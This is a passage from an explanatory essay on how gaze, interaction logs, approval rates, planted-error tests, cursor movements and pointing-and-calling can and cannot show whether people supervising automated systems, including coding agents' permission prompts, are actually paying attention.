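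The doctors fixated on the explanations 94 times on average in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear difference, but calculated that they had too few doctors to detect one. They also tested whether gaze was linked to the advice's influence, which they measured as the change in a doctor's dose divided by the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's. If a doctor first chose 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150, the influence was 50 divided by 200, or 0.25. Doctors who made more fixations were not clearly more or less influenced. The study therefore gives no good evidence that looking at the explanations was associated with rejecting unsafe advice, but it is too small to rule this out.

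Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, which makes the result less surprising. A doctor might have noticed that an explanation fitted the dose badly, but nothing in the explanations distinguished a safe dose from an unsafe one. Like the coding agent's stated reason, they could not be used to check the recommendation, so more attention to them would probably not have helped. The result might be different with explanations that exposed the error.

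The doctors still rated the explanations as useful, giving them an average of 3.2 out of 4. Their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how often they had looked at each. Surveying the doctors would therefore have led to different conclusions than tracking their eyes about which explanations they used.

### How advice moves the eyes

In the intensive-care study, the doctors saw the advice after they had finished their own assessment. Seeing advice while still examining the evidence can change which evidence people examine.

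In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (Gommers et al., 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With the AI, the radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts more accurately and took about the same time. They spent longer looking at the regions that contained cancer, and their fixations covered less of the breast overall.

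This is a good trade if the AI marks the right places. If it misses a cancer, the same change could do harm, because the radiologist may spend less time on the part of the breast where the cancer is. Better average accuracy does not show how often that happens. A study would have to analyze the cancers the AI failed to mark separately, and check whether the radiologists' eyes reached them as often as they did without support.

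Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, asked 54 people to judge whether claims were true, using a passage of evidence on the screen. Each person judged four claims without advice, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect AI advice. People made fewer fixations on the claim and its evidence with correct advice than with no advice. They looked at the evidence more with incorrect advice than with correct advice, which suggests that some of them noticed a conflict and went back to the text.

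Sun's participants went back to the evidence, whereas the intensive-care doctors did not, and the difference in procedure may explain this. Sun's participants saw the evidence and the advice together, before they had committed to an answer. They also had little to read, so going back took only a few seconds.

Incorrect advice did not make their judgments significantly worse. They were right 78 per cent of the time without advice, 77 per cent with correct advice and 82 per cent with incorrect advice. But incorrect advice raised their confidence about as much as correct advice did. On a seven-point scale, it rose from 5.2 without advice to 5.9 with correct advice and 5.8 with incorrect advice.

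### Signs that attention has lapsed

Those studies measured where people looked when they had something to judge. Supervisors also spend long periods waiting, and a system that could detect when their attention had drifted might alert them before the next decision.

Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate two reasons a supervisor's attention may lapse. She may disengage because nothing has happened for a while, or become less alert because she has been working for a long time. Twelve volunteers, none of them described as pilots, watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Speed, altitude, heading and flap position varied slightly throughout. Now and then the autopilot made a large change to one of them, and the volunteer had to press a key to indicate whether it was in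 the same direction as the previous large change. If it was, the autopilot's action counted as correct. The wait between large changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and short waits were the most common.

The volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits. Their accuracy, about 90 per cent, did not clearly change with the length of the wait or over the session. Ficarella and colleagues examined the eye-tracking data from the four seconds before each change, when the display showed only the background wobble.

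Long waits and long sessions affected people's eyes differently. The study's estimates imply that people made roughly 10 per cent fewer saccades (rapid eye movements) after the longest wait than after the shortest, and that their fixations were fewer and about 3 per cent longer. As the session went on, the number of saccades stayed about the same, but people blinked more often and for longer. The estimates imply about 60 per cent more blinks in the last tenth of the session than in the first. People's eyelids also seemed to droop slightly, although this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

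It is less clear that the effect of a long wait is disengagement. Ficarella and colleagues assumed that longer waits would make people disengage, and did not ask the volunteers what they were thinking about. Someone who has seen nothing happen for a minute may scan the display less because her mind has wandered, or because she has learned that scanning it is not worth much effort. Looking less at something that seldom changes can be good monitoring, as with Senders's dials.

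The effects are also too small to be much use for judging a person's readiness at a particular moment. Ficarella and colleagues trained a program to predict from eye movements whether a person's next response would be fast or slow. At best it was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An alarm based on that program would often sound when the supervisor was ready to respond and often miss moments when she wasn't. It might do better with longer recordings, or with pilots on real flights whose lapses are deeper than those of laboratory volunteers, but that remains to be tested.

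Sun and colleagues attempted something similar in their fact-checking experiment, using eye movements to predict whether a person's judgment was correct. Most of their models did about as well as a program that always answers "correct". The models were about 79 per cent accurate, and the participants were right about 79 per cent of the time. The researchers take this accuracy as evidence that gaze carries robust information about whether a judgment is correct, but it doesn't show that.

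The AUC (area under the curve) is a fairer measure. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen correct judgment above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a model that has learned nothing gets about 0.5. For models that used only eye movements and pooled all the trials, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. Eye movements therefore gave, at best, a little information about whether someone was about to make a mistake.

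The models predicted people's reported mental effort and confidence somewhat better, with AUCs of up to 0.69 and 0.67. Adding facts about the person, such as age, experience with AI and general readiness to trust technology, usually helped. The relation between gaze and these reports also depended on whether people had correct advice, incorrect advice or none. Choosing the right model for real approvals would therefore require knowing whether the system's advice was correct, and if that were known, the overseer would have little left to check.

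### Does less looking mean more trust?

Researchers sometimes treat gaze as a measure of trust, on the assumption that people will watch a machine if they expect it to fail and look elsewhere if they trust it. If this held generally, an eye tracker could measure trust continuously without interrupting anyone with a questionnaire.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, which nobody can observe directly, and distinguish it from the behaviour that may express it. Looking away from a machine is behaviour, and it has causes other than trust. In the checking threshold p × d × L > c, trusting the agent lowers the biologist's estimate of p, the chance of harm. But she will also check less if a backup lowers L or a slow-opening folder raises c. Fatigue or a pressing deadline could also reduce her checking without increasing her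 trust in the agent.

The claim also depends on what people are looking at. Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, analysed an experiment in which 35 people worked out what a structure of blocks would look like from above or below. They answered by filling in squares on a grid, and after four squares they saw an AI's suggested answer. The longer people looked at the suggestion, the more their final answers agreed with it and the more they said they had relied on it. This is the opposite of what the simple claim predicts, but it makes sense, since people have to look at an answer to copy it.

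The intensive-care doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, and they usually rejected that advice. A long look at a recommendation can therefore mean that someone is adopting it or that she finds it hard to believe. How much she looks at independent evidence, such as the patient's chart or the contents of a folder, is probably a better sign of whether she is relying on the AI. This sign is also unreliable when she has already examined the evidence and remembers it.

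Reliance is also different from trust. According to Nagendran and colleagues' summary of the original analysis of the blocks experiment, gaze on the suggestion correlated with reliance but not with how much people said they trusted the AI. People can rely on an adviser they do not much trust if they find the task hard and have no better source. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a person who solves the puzzle alone will agree with an accurate AI without using its suggestion.

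Cao and colleagues found further signs that these measures capture different things. Each person's agreement with the AI varied more from puzzle to puzzle in the group with an inaccurate AI than in the group with an accurate one, but the time each person spent looking at the AI's suggestions varied about as much in both groups.

Gaze can still help researchers study trust if they hold the stakes, the effort of checking and the competing tasks constant, and ask people separately how much they trust the system. Without those controls, a drop in looking is easy to misread. If the biologist makes a backup at lunchtime and stops opening folders in the afternoon, her gaze record will look like growing trust in the agent, even though she is relying on the backup.

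## What interaction logs show about approvals

The software that asks overseers for approval can easily log what they do, whereas few overseers wear eye-tracking glasses at work. Researchers can use the log to calculate how often overseers approve, how long they take, which evidence they open and what tests they run. If someone has planted errors among the requests, researchers can also calculate the share that overseers catch. Each of these measures is generally better evidence of attention than the one before it, and harder to obtain.

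### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 requests, one of them harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only that one and approves 99.9 per cent. A careless reviewer clicks "Allow" every time and approves 100 per cent. Their approval rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, although only the perfect reviewer caught the harmful request. A third reviewer might refuse 30 harmless requests because she dislikes the agent's file names, and approve the harmful one. Her approval rate would be 97 per cent, so she would look the most vigilant of the three.

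If h is the share of requests that are harmful, k the share of harmful requests a reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless requests she refuses, then

refusal rate = h × k + (1 − h) × f.

When only 0.1 per cent of requests are harmful (h = 0.001), refusals of harmful requests cannot exceed 0.1 per cent of all requests. All other refusals are of harmless requests, so the refusal rate mostly measures how often the reviewer and the agent disagree about ordinary matters.

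*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives the figure as 97 per cent. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, infers from the August figure that many users click reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't show it. If one command in a thousand is harmful, at least 29 of every 30 refusals at the 97 per cent rate were of harmless commands, and the rate would be almost the same whether users caught all the harmful ones or none. The approval rate may have risen from 93 to 97 per cent because users became less careful, or because the agent proposed fewer commands that they didn't want.

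Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they don't simply agree to whatever it proposes. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command does, and they may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. The difference in rejection rates fits Anthropic's view that people scrutinise plans more closely than commands, but it would also appear if they read both with equal care.

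The approval rate also excludes permission that users gave in advance. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. Users who turned off the prompts because they were tired of clicking no longer affect the approval rate.

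Hospitals have a similar statistic, the share of medication warnings that doctors override. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a study of nearly 340,000 overrides. Almost all overrides of warnings about duplicate drugs or allergies were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not, a difference that a single override rate would not show.

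A logged acceptance may not mean that the user kept the suggestion as written. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 students who spent up to an hour on a programming problem while a tool called Clover suggested code one line at a time, which they could accept by pressing Tab. On average, students accepted a line and kept it unchanged 17.1 times, and accepted a line and immediately edited it 17.7 times. A log of key presses alone would therefore have shown about twice as many acceptances as a log that counted only the lines kept unchanged.

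### How long people take

Decision times put an upper limit on how much an overseer can have read. People typically read about four words a second, so an approval box that stays open for three seconds gives them time to read about a dozen.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) covers 1.2 million pop-up alerts that clinicians at Duke University's hospitals and clinics received over 17 months. They closed 67 per cent of the alerts about inpatients and 39 per cent of those about outpatients in under three seconds. Hospital researchers call the time an alert stays open "alert dwell time", although it doesn't show how long anyone looked at the alert.

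Clinicians can close an alert quickly without being careless. Most of these alerts concerned missing data, paperwork or forgotten tasks, and a clinician can recognise a familiar reminder at a glance. Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the others. Clinicians may have spent some of the extra time typing, because safety alerts were more likely to require a written reply or a change to an order. The study left out warnings about drug interactions because the system could not time them accurately.

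When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, clinicians kept it open for a median of ten seconds in the first two months and six seconds from the third month on. They may have stopped reading it or learned to read it faster.

Baysari, Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of frequent alerts in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*. They had 127 university students enter 60 prescriptions into a hospital prescribing system. Depending on the group, 10, 50 or 80 per cent of the orders triggered alerts. Everyone then entered the same 20 prescriptions and saw the same ten alerts. The 10 per cent group kept each alert open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), who introduced this measure in *Alert dwell time*, had found a similar pattern in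 a children's hospital, where clinicians spent seven seconds on frequent alerts and 11 on those that appeared only once.

But the faster students were no less accurate. The groups responded correctly to 87, 91 and 86 per cent of the alerts, in order of how many they had seen before, and the time a student spent on an alert did not predict whether the response was correct. Baysari and colleagues suggest that students who saw many alerts learned that they didn't need to read them. Practice could also explain the faster responses, because the group with the most alerts had already dealt with about 48 and the group with the fewest only about six. Doctors might behave differently, since many of the students had no medical training and all were told to work quickly. Still, a fall in decision time alone does not show that review has got worse.

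Practice is a less convincing explanation when decisions take about a second. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents ProPublica cited, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

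Some claims may have taken longer than the average, but the doctors cannot have read most of the files at that rate. They should have read them if the decisions required medical judgment about the patient, because the files probably contained decisive cues. If the doctors only had to compare the procedure with the diagnosis, a computer could do that, and their second of attention added almost nothing.

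Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented the process, which it calls PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). It described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company also said that PxDx does not deny patients care, because the review happens only after treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. The timing of the review affects how much harm a wrong denial does, but a patient can still get an unexpected bill, and the timing does not show that a doctor considered the claim.

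Lawsuits followed, and Cigna asked a court to dismiss one, calling ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with other state regulators. The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, had also written to the company about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions. Successful appeals, unlike decision times alone, are evidence that some denials were wrong. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate may overstate the share of all denials that were wrong.

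### Which evidence people open

A log of which evidence someone opened can show whether they obtained a decisive cue. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe lists of medicines for fictional patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for the patient. In some tasks the software warned about the dangerous medicine, and in others the warning system was off. In the rest, the software warned about a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one.

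The software had a built-in drug reference where the students could look up any medicine. The experimenters had told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should check every warning against the reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the log to see whether students had opened the entry for the dangerous medicine. Each row below covers 240 tasks, two per student.

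| Warnings | Opened the entry | Missed the error after opening it | Missed the error without opening it | Missed the error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 47% | 35% | 57% | 47% |
| Correct | 44% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Wrong | 15% | 46% | 83% | 77% |

Every student worked under all three conditions, and the experimenters randomised which patients appeared in each. The faulty warnings therefore very probably caused the fall from 47 to 15 per cent in how often students opened the decisive entry. The evidence that opening the entry prevented errors is weaker, because a student who already suspected the medicine had more reason to look it up.

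The log also doesn't record the checking that students did in their heads. When they did not open the entry, they caught 43 per cent of the errors with warnings off, but only 17 per cent when the warnings were on and wrong. Perhaps they used their own knowledge less when they thought the software was checking for them. The comparison is imperfect because the students who left the entry closed were not all the same people in the two conditions. But a researcher who counted only opened entries would record the same amount of checking for these students in both conditions.

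Which entries people open also depends on where the software directs them. In the tasks with wrong warnings, students opened the entry for the safe medicine the software had flagged 49 per cent of the time, about three times as often as the entry for the dangerous one. The warning named the safe medicine and gave direct access to its entry. Students had to pick the dangerous one out of a list of three or eight medicines, with nothing to draw attention to it.

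Students wrongly withheld the safe medicine 147 times, and in 51 of those cases, about a third, they had opened the entry that contradicted the warning. They missed 185 errors, and had opened the decisive entry in only 17 of those cases. A reminder to open the reference might therefore have prevented many of the missed errors, but it would not have helped the students who withheld the safe medicine after opening the entry.

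### Hiding the evidence until someone clicks

Students had to open a drug entry to read it, so the log of look-ups shows which entries they could have read. An experimenter can do the same for every cue by hiding each one until the person clicks on it, as Manzey and colleagues did with the readings in their simulated life-support system. In the biologist's permission prompt, the command, the folder's contents and her original request could each sit behind a labelled button. The log would then record which she opened, in what order and for how long.

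The extra effort of clicking can change what a sensible person checks. Suppose looking at her original request would save the biologist one second of later repair work on average. Under the threshold p × d × L > c, a 0.3-second glance is worth it, but a two-second click is not. She might then read the request on an ordinary screen but skip it in the experiment, where she has to click. The log would be accurate, but it would make her seem less careful than she is at work. She might also rely on memory instead of opening the request a second time.

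The buttons can also make people check more. A button labelled "Original request" reminds the biologist that the request matters, which an ordinary prompt does not do. If she knows somebody is counting her clicks, she may open all three items without reading them. To estimate the distortion, an experimenter could show another group the same prompts with everything visible and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

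### What tests people run

Running a test can reveal information that no document contains, and a failed test is harder to overlook than a sentence in a drug reference. But a test is evidence of verification only if the error would make it fail. If an agent has swapped two columns of the biologist's data, a test that only checks whether the program crashes will still pass. A record of what each test could have detected is therefore much more useful than a count of tests.

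The students who used Clover ran their code 15.5 times on average, and each run showed which of 26 tests the code passed. Those who ran it more often tended to pass slightly more tests in the end (a correlation of 0.26). They also tended to respond to suggestions faster and to accept more of the wrong lines the researchers had planted. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the code to check them.

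That can be a reasonable way to review a line of code, because the student can undo it if a test fails. It would be a terrible way to review `rm -rf results`, because when an action can't be undone, the timing of a test in the log matters as much as the test itself. The biologist would have to test the command without running it on her data, for example by listing the folder's files or trying the command on a copy.

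### How many planted errors people catch

The measures so far record what people did but not whether it worked, which planted errors can show. In Clover, a planted error might be `count--`, which lowers a counter, where the student needed `count++`, which raises it. Students failed the check if they kept the wrong line and passed if they ignored, deleted or immediately corrected it.

Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with Tab tended to fail more checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a student who accepts everything must fail every check and one who accepts nothing must pass them all. To find out whether a student can tell good lines from bad, a researcher has to compare the student's acceptance rates for good suggestions and planted errors. A student who accepts 80 per cent of both isn't distinguishing between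 them, but one who accepts 80 per cent of the good suggestions and 20 per cent of the errors is.

Students who took longer to respond to suggestions failed somewhat fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26) but also passed slightly fewer of the final tests (−0.17). Hutchison and colleagues state in their discussion that longer times went with slightly better performance, which contradicts their results. With only 55 students, correlations this small could be due to chance. Students who failed a check could also still find and fix the wrong line later.

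#### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic planted errors among permission prompts on a much larger scale. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

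Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, caught the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated classifier, a program that can approve or block an agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5 per cent, and missed the other 110, so they would have added very little as a second line of defence.

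This is far better evidence of poor review than the 97 per cent approval rate, because Anthropic knew that all of these commands should have been refused. The sample is also large enough that chance could shift the testers' result by only about two percentage points either way. But Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default in Claude Code, and has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interruption, so independent researchers should repeat the study.

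The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a command without reading it, even if it deleted everything. L in the threshold was therefore close to zero for them. Someone with four months of measurements in the folder might read more carefully. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they may have thought the evaluation was of their code.

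Some testers may also have read the command without understanding it. Lyell's students missed 47 per cent of the dangerous medicines even with warnings off, which suggests that many errors in that experiment came from gaps in knowledge or too little checking rather than trust in the software. Anthropic reports no comparable baseline. It could get one by showing the same commands one at a time to a group of testers told to look for danger. If they caught 90 per cent of the dangerous commands, inattention would explain most of the failures in the main study, but if they caught 30 per cent, lack of knowledge would explain much more.

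Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this study, so the classifier could have scored well by blocking almost everything. It probably did not block that much, because Anthropic had reported in March that the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Repeated harmless prompts may have worn down the testers' attention. But Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the command's position at random, and if it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who had been clicking fastest all along. Even if fatigue from a long session caused the whole decline,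 it cannot explain why about 83 per cent missed the command early on.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. These users had their own work at stake, so one objection to the tester study does not apply here. But they chose which mode to use, and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. The figures also don't measure how often harm occurs in unflagged sessions.

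#### Testing one overseer

One planted command per person can give a good estimate for a group but a poor one for any individual. To estimate one overseer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, a researcher would need around 100 harmful requests. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, the overseer would have to review about 100,000 to see that many, and someone would have to identify the harmful ones she approved. Planting harmful requests is much quicker, but it can change how she works. If one request in 20 is planted, harmful requests are 50 times as common as in her ordinary work. Once she notices, she has good reason to check more closely, and the test will overestimate her usual catch rate.

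## What gestures, cursor movements and spoken checks show

People who supervise a machine also move and speak. Some of their movements are unprompted, such as running the cursor along a line of text, leaning towards the screen, or pointing at things while explaining them. A procedure may require others, as when a Japanese train driver points at a signal and names its colour. Some devices also require a movement as proof that a person is there. For example, a car may switch off its automated steering unless the driver holds the wheel. Most of these signs are cheaper to record than gaze, but there is less evidence linking them to good supervision than there is for gaze and interaction logs.

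### Where the cursor goes

A website can record the cursor's position many times a second without extra equipment, so researchers have long hoped to use it as a stand-in for gaze. It works moderately well on web pages. *Voila-A* (2024), a paper on training AI models on people's gaze, cites four studies of web search and browsing that found a high correlation between cursor and gaze, with a closer match vertically than horizontally. Another study, cited in *Enriching Verbal Feedback from Usability Testing* (2023), found the two in the same area of the page at least 75 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive if the areas were large, since the cursor and the eyes will often share a large area by chance.

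*Tri-Cam* (2024) describes a gaze tracker built from several cameras. Its developers wanted to use ordinary mouse clicks as a sign of where people were looking. They first kept only clicks in the kinds of application where cursor and gaze tend to agree. At these 15,526 clicks, the gaze was still 4.9 centimetres from the cursor on average. Stricter criteria, including a limit on how long the user held the button down, reduced the distance to 3.28 centimetres but left only 2,381 clicks. On the biologist's monitor, those distances are about eight and five lines of code.

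People also have a reason to look where the cursor is when they click. In games, though, they almost never look there, according to *Tri-Cam*, and people watching a video may click anywhere on it to pause. Much supervision resembles watching a video, because the supervisor follows what the machine does and has no reason to touch the mouse.

People also use the cursor differently. *Enriching Verbal Feedback from Usability Testing* cites work by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which some people pointed at things with the cursor, while others left it idle or used it only to scroll. If the permission prompts always appear in the same place, the biologist may leave her cursor on "Allow" all morning. Its position would be the same whether or not she read the folder's name.

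*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) comes closer to AI oversight, because it uses crowdworkers' mouse movements and gaze as feedback for training language models. But the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, and the webcam tracker calibrated itself on the assumption that they looked at each button they clicked. People without that instruction may move the mouse quite differently. None of these studies asked people to approve or refuse an automated system's actions, so they don't show whether cursor movements can reveal that an overseer skipped a cue.

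### What hands show that speech leaves out

The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that children can express things in gesture that they don't say. In one task, an experimenter pours water from a tall, thin glass into a short, wide dish and asks whether the amount has changed. A child may answer that there is less water because the dish is lower, while tracing its width with her hands. She has noticed the width but doesn't mention it. Children who often produced such mismatches were more likely to benefit from a lesson on the task than children whose gestures matched their words.

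Gestures could help show whether an overseer understands a cue, which is hard to tell from gaze and clicks. Suppose the biologist explains that the agent is "removing its temporary files" while her finger circles the whole folder on the screen. The gesture would suggest that she has noticed how much the command covers, but a transcript of her words would not include it.

But she would have to be explaining herself to somebody, and overseers mostly click without speaking. Asking her for an explanation before each approval would probably change how she checks. The researchers also understood the children's task completely, so they knew which features a gesture might refer to. Experiments on how children learn don't establish that gestures predict whether an adult will catch a machine's mistake. Leaning forward is even harder to interpret, because the text may be interesting or just small. A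 pause in a developer's typing is similarly ambiguous.

### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway crews point and speak because their rules require it. *Pointing and Calling*, a Nippon.com article by a former train conductor, traces the practice to steam locomotives, whose engineers and assistants called out the signals and their status. Instruction manuals began including the calls in the 1910s, and crews added pointing in the late 1920s. The national railway added pointing to its regulations in 1970. Factories and construction sites also use the method.

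A guide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare sets out the procedure:

1. Look at the thing to be checked.
2. Stretch out the right arm, point at it with the index finger and say what it is.
3. Draw the hand back to the ear and consider whether everything really is in order.
4. If it is, swing the hand down towards the target and say "Yoshi!" ("Good!").

Saying the name aloud is better evidence of reading than a fixation. If the biologist had to point at the folder and say "results", she would struggle to do it while thinking only about her article, at least the first few times. But she would make the judgment while pausing with her hand by her ear, and an onlooker can't tell whether she is thinking or just holding her hand there.

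#### The experiment behind the famous figure

According to *Pointing and Calling*, experiments by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute showed that the method reduces errors to one-sixth. The ministry's guide gives the figures, which it attributes to the institute and dates to 1994:

| Before pressing a button, people | Wrong presses per 100 |
|---|---|
| did nothing extra | 2.38 |
| only called | 1.00 |
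| only pointed | 0.75 |
| pointed and called | 0.38 |

These are almost certainly results from the experiment in Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*, which had the same four conditions. According to Haga (2017), *How can psychology contribute to safety?*, coloured circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants pressed the button for each colour as quickly and accurately as they could. Haga assigned them to the conditions at random. Neither his account nor the ministry's guide states how many people took part, so readers cannot tell from either how precise the one-sixth figure is.

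In the 1996 experiment, people who pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than those in any other condition. Pointing alone also helped, but the improvement from calling alone was not statistically significant. The Japan Times (2008), however, reported that errors dropped "significantly" with either one. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) reports that the experiment was based on one from 1965 by Kiyomiya and colleagues, who also found fewer errors with pointing and calling.

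The method therefore has some experimental support, but only for a narrow kind of error. The participants had the circle in front of them and knew which button went with it, so their mistakes were slips from working fast. The biologist is more likely to approve a command without comparing it with the folder and her original request than to hit "Allow" by accident. Haga's participants had no proposal to reject, so the experiment gives no evidence that pointing would prevent five-sixths of bad approvals.

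#### What pointing does to the eyes

There are several possible explanations for the reduction in errors. Pointing may direct attention to the target, moving and speaking may make people more alert, and using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles together may make the check more reliable. The procedure may also stop people from reacting too hastily. Haga wrote in 2007 that the reaction times from the 1996 experiment gave this last idea some support, but in 2017 he reported that they did not differ significantly between the conditions.

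The effect on attention is easier to test. In Haga (2007), *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*, 20 students wore an eye tracker and watched a row of seven boxes on a large screen. A triangle or square appeared for three-quarters of a second in one of the outer boxes, followed by another shape in the middle. The students had to click if the shapes matched. Half were told to point at every shape, and nobody was allowed to speak.

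The students who pointed moved their eyes all the way to the first shape in 95.7 per cent of trials, compared with 75.2 per cent for the others. Their eyes stayed there longer, for 0.45 seconds instead of 0.37. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 97 and 98 per cent, because Haga deliberately chose a task that people could do without looking carefully.

In the last of the 60 trials, the first shape was a triangle with a gap at its tip. Afterwards, three of the ten students who had pointed said they had noticed the gap, as did two of the ten who had not pointed. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real benefit, and the gap did not matter to the task. Pointing made the students look more reliably, but most of those who pointed still did not notice the unexpected gap.

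Checking drug names is closer to an approval, because a similar name can hide a dangerous mistake. Mitobe and Higuchi (2016), in *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*, showed 16 people four names at a time and asked whether a particular drug was among them. Pointing led to more and longer fixations on each name. Pointing also reduced errors when exactly one name resembled the target, but they did not find this benefit with other numbers of similar names. They suggest that pointing helps mainly when people would otherwise make many errors.

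Shinohara and colleagues tested whether pointing and calling helps people recall what to do. Their 20 participants judged pairs of digits by one of three rules, and a cue before each pair indicated which rule to apply. When the rule kept changing, people who pointed at the cue and named it responded faster to the digits, with no change in accuracy. Pointing and calling also affected how long they took to prepare, so it may not have saved time overall.

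Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, report five more experiments supporting five such functions, including faster eye movements and stronger memory. Haga co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent confirmation of his earlier work.

#### When the gesture becomes a habit

A required gesture helps only if people perform it. For the master's thesis *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, on the use of pointing and calling in construction, Hamaguchi (2021) observed a site in Osaka for a day. Seventy tasks called for the method, and Hamaguchi did not see it used in any of them. One site on one day cannot represent the whole industry, but it shows that a rule requiring a check is not evidence that workers perform it.

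People can apparently also perform the gesture without attending to it, so that it no longer guides their attention. *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, a bachelor's thesis (Kajita, 2017), examined how time pressure affects pointing and calling. In the first experiment, pointing and calling still reduced errors in a checking task when people had to hurry, although pointing may have made the items easier to find. In the second, people under time pressure responded faster and seemed to pay little attention to pointing.

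*Pointing and Calling* is by a former conductor who at first thought the gestures were "just for show". Soon after he began working alone, he signalled a train to leave a minute early without having called out the departure time. The driver, who knew the timetable, noticed and waited. The call might have prevented the conductor's mistake, but a second person's check kept the train from leaving early.

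Requiring more calls can make checking worse. Shinohara and colleagues warn that operators with many signals to check may become overloaded and tired, and may make errors because the calls leave them short of time. If the biologist had to point and call for all thirty of her permission prompts, she would have good reason to do it by reflex. The procedure is more plausible for a few actions that she can't undo.

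### Reading out the autopilot's mode

Airline pilots have a similar practice. Many airlines require them to read out changes in the autopilot's mode. At some airlines, when one pilot sets a new target altitude for the autopilot, both pilots point at the number and say it. The other pilot can then compare what he hears with the display and the instruction from air traffic control.

Speech has an advantage over gaze because a colleague can hear a wrong call, or notice a missing one, in time to act. An eye tracker's record helps only if a person or program analyses it during the flight. The biologist works alone, so nobody would hear her read out the wrong folder.

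A pilot still has to notice that the mode has changed before calling it out, and the pilots in the simulator study by Sarter and colleagues often didn't. A pilot can also correctly read out "VNAV speed", the name of a Boeing mode that controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, without knowing what the aircraft will do next. It would be a better test of understanding to have the pilot say what he expects the aircraft to do, such as "climbing, levelling off at ten thousand feet". The other pilot could then disagree with the prediction as well as the reading.

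### Hands on the wheel

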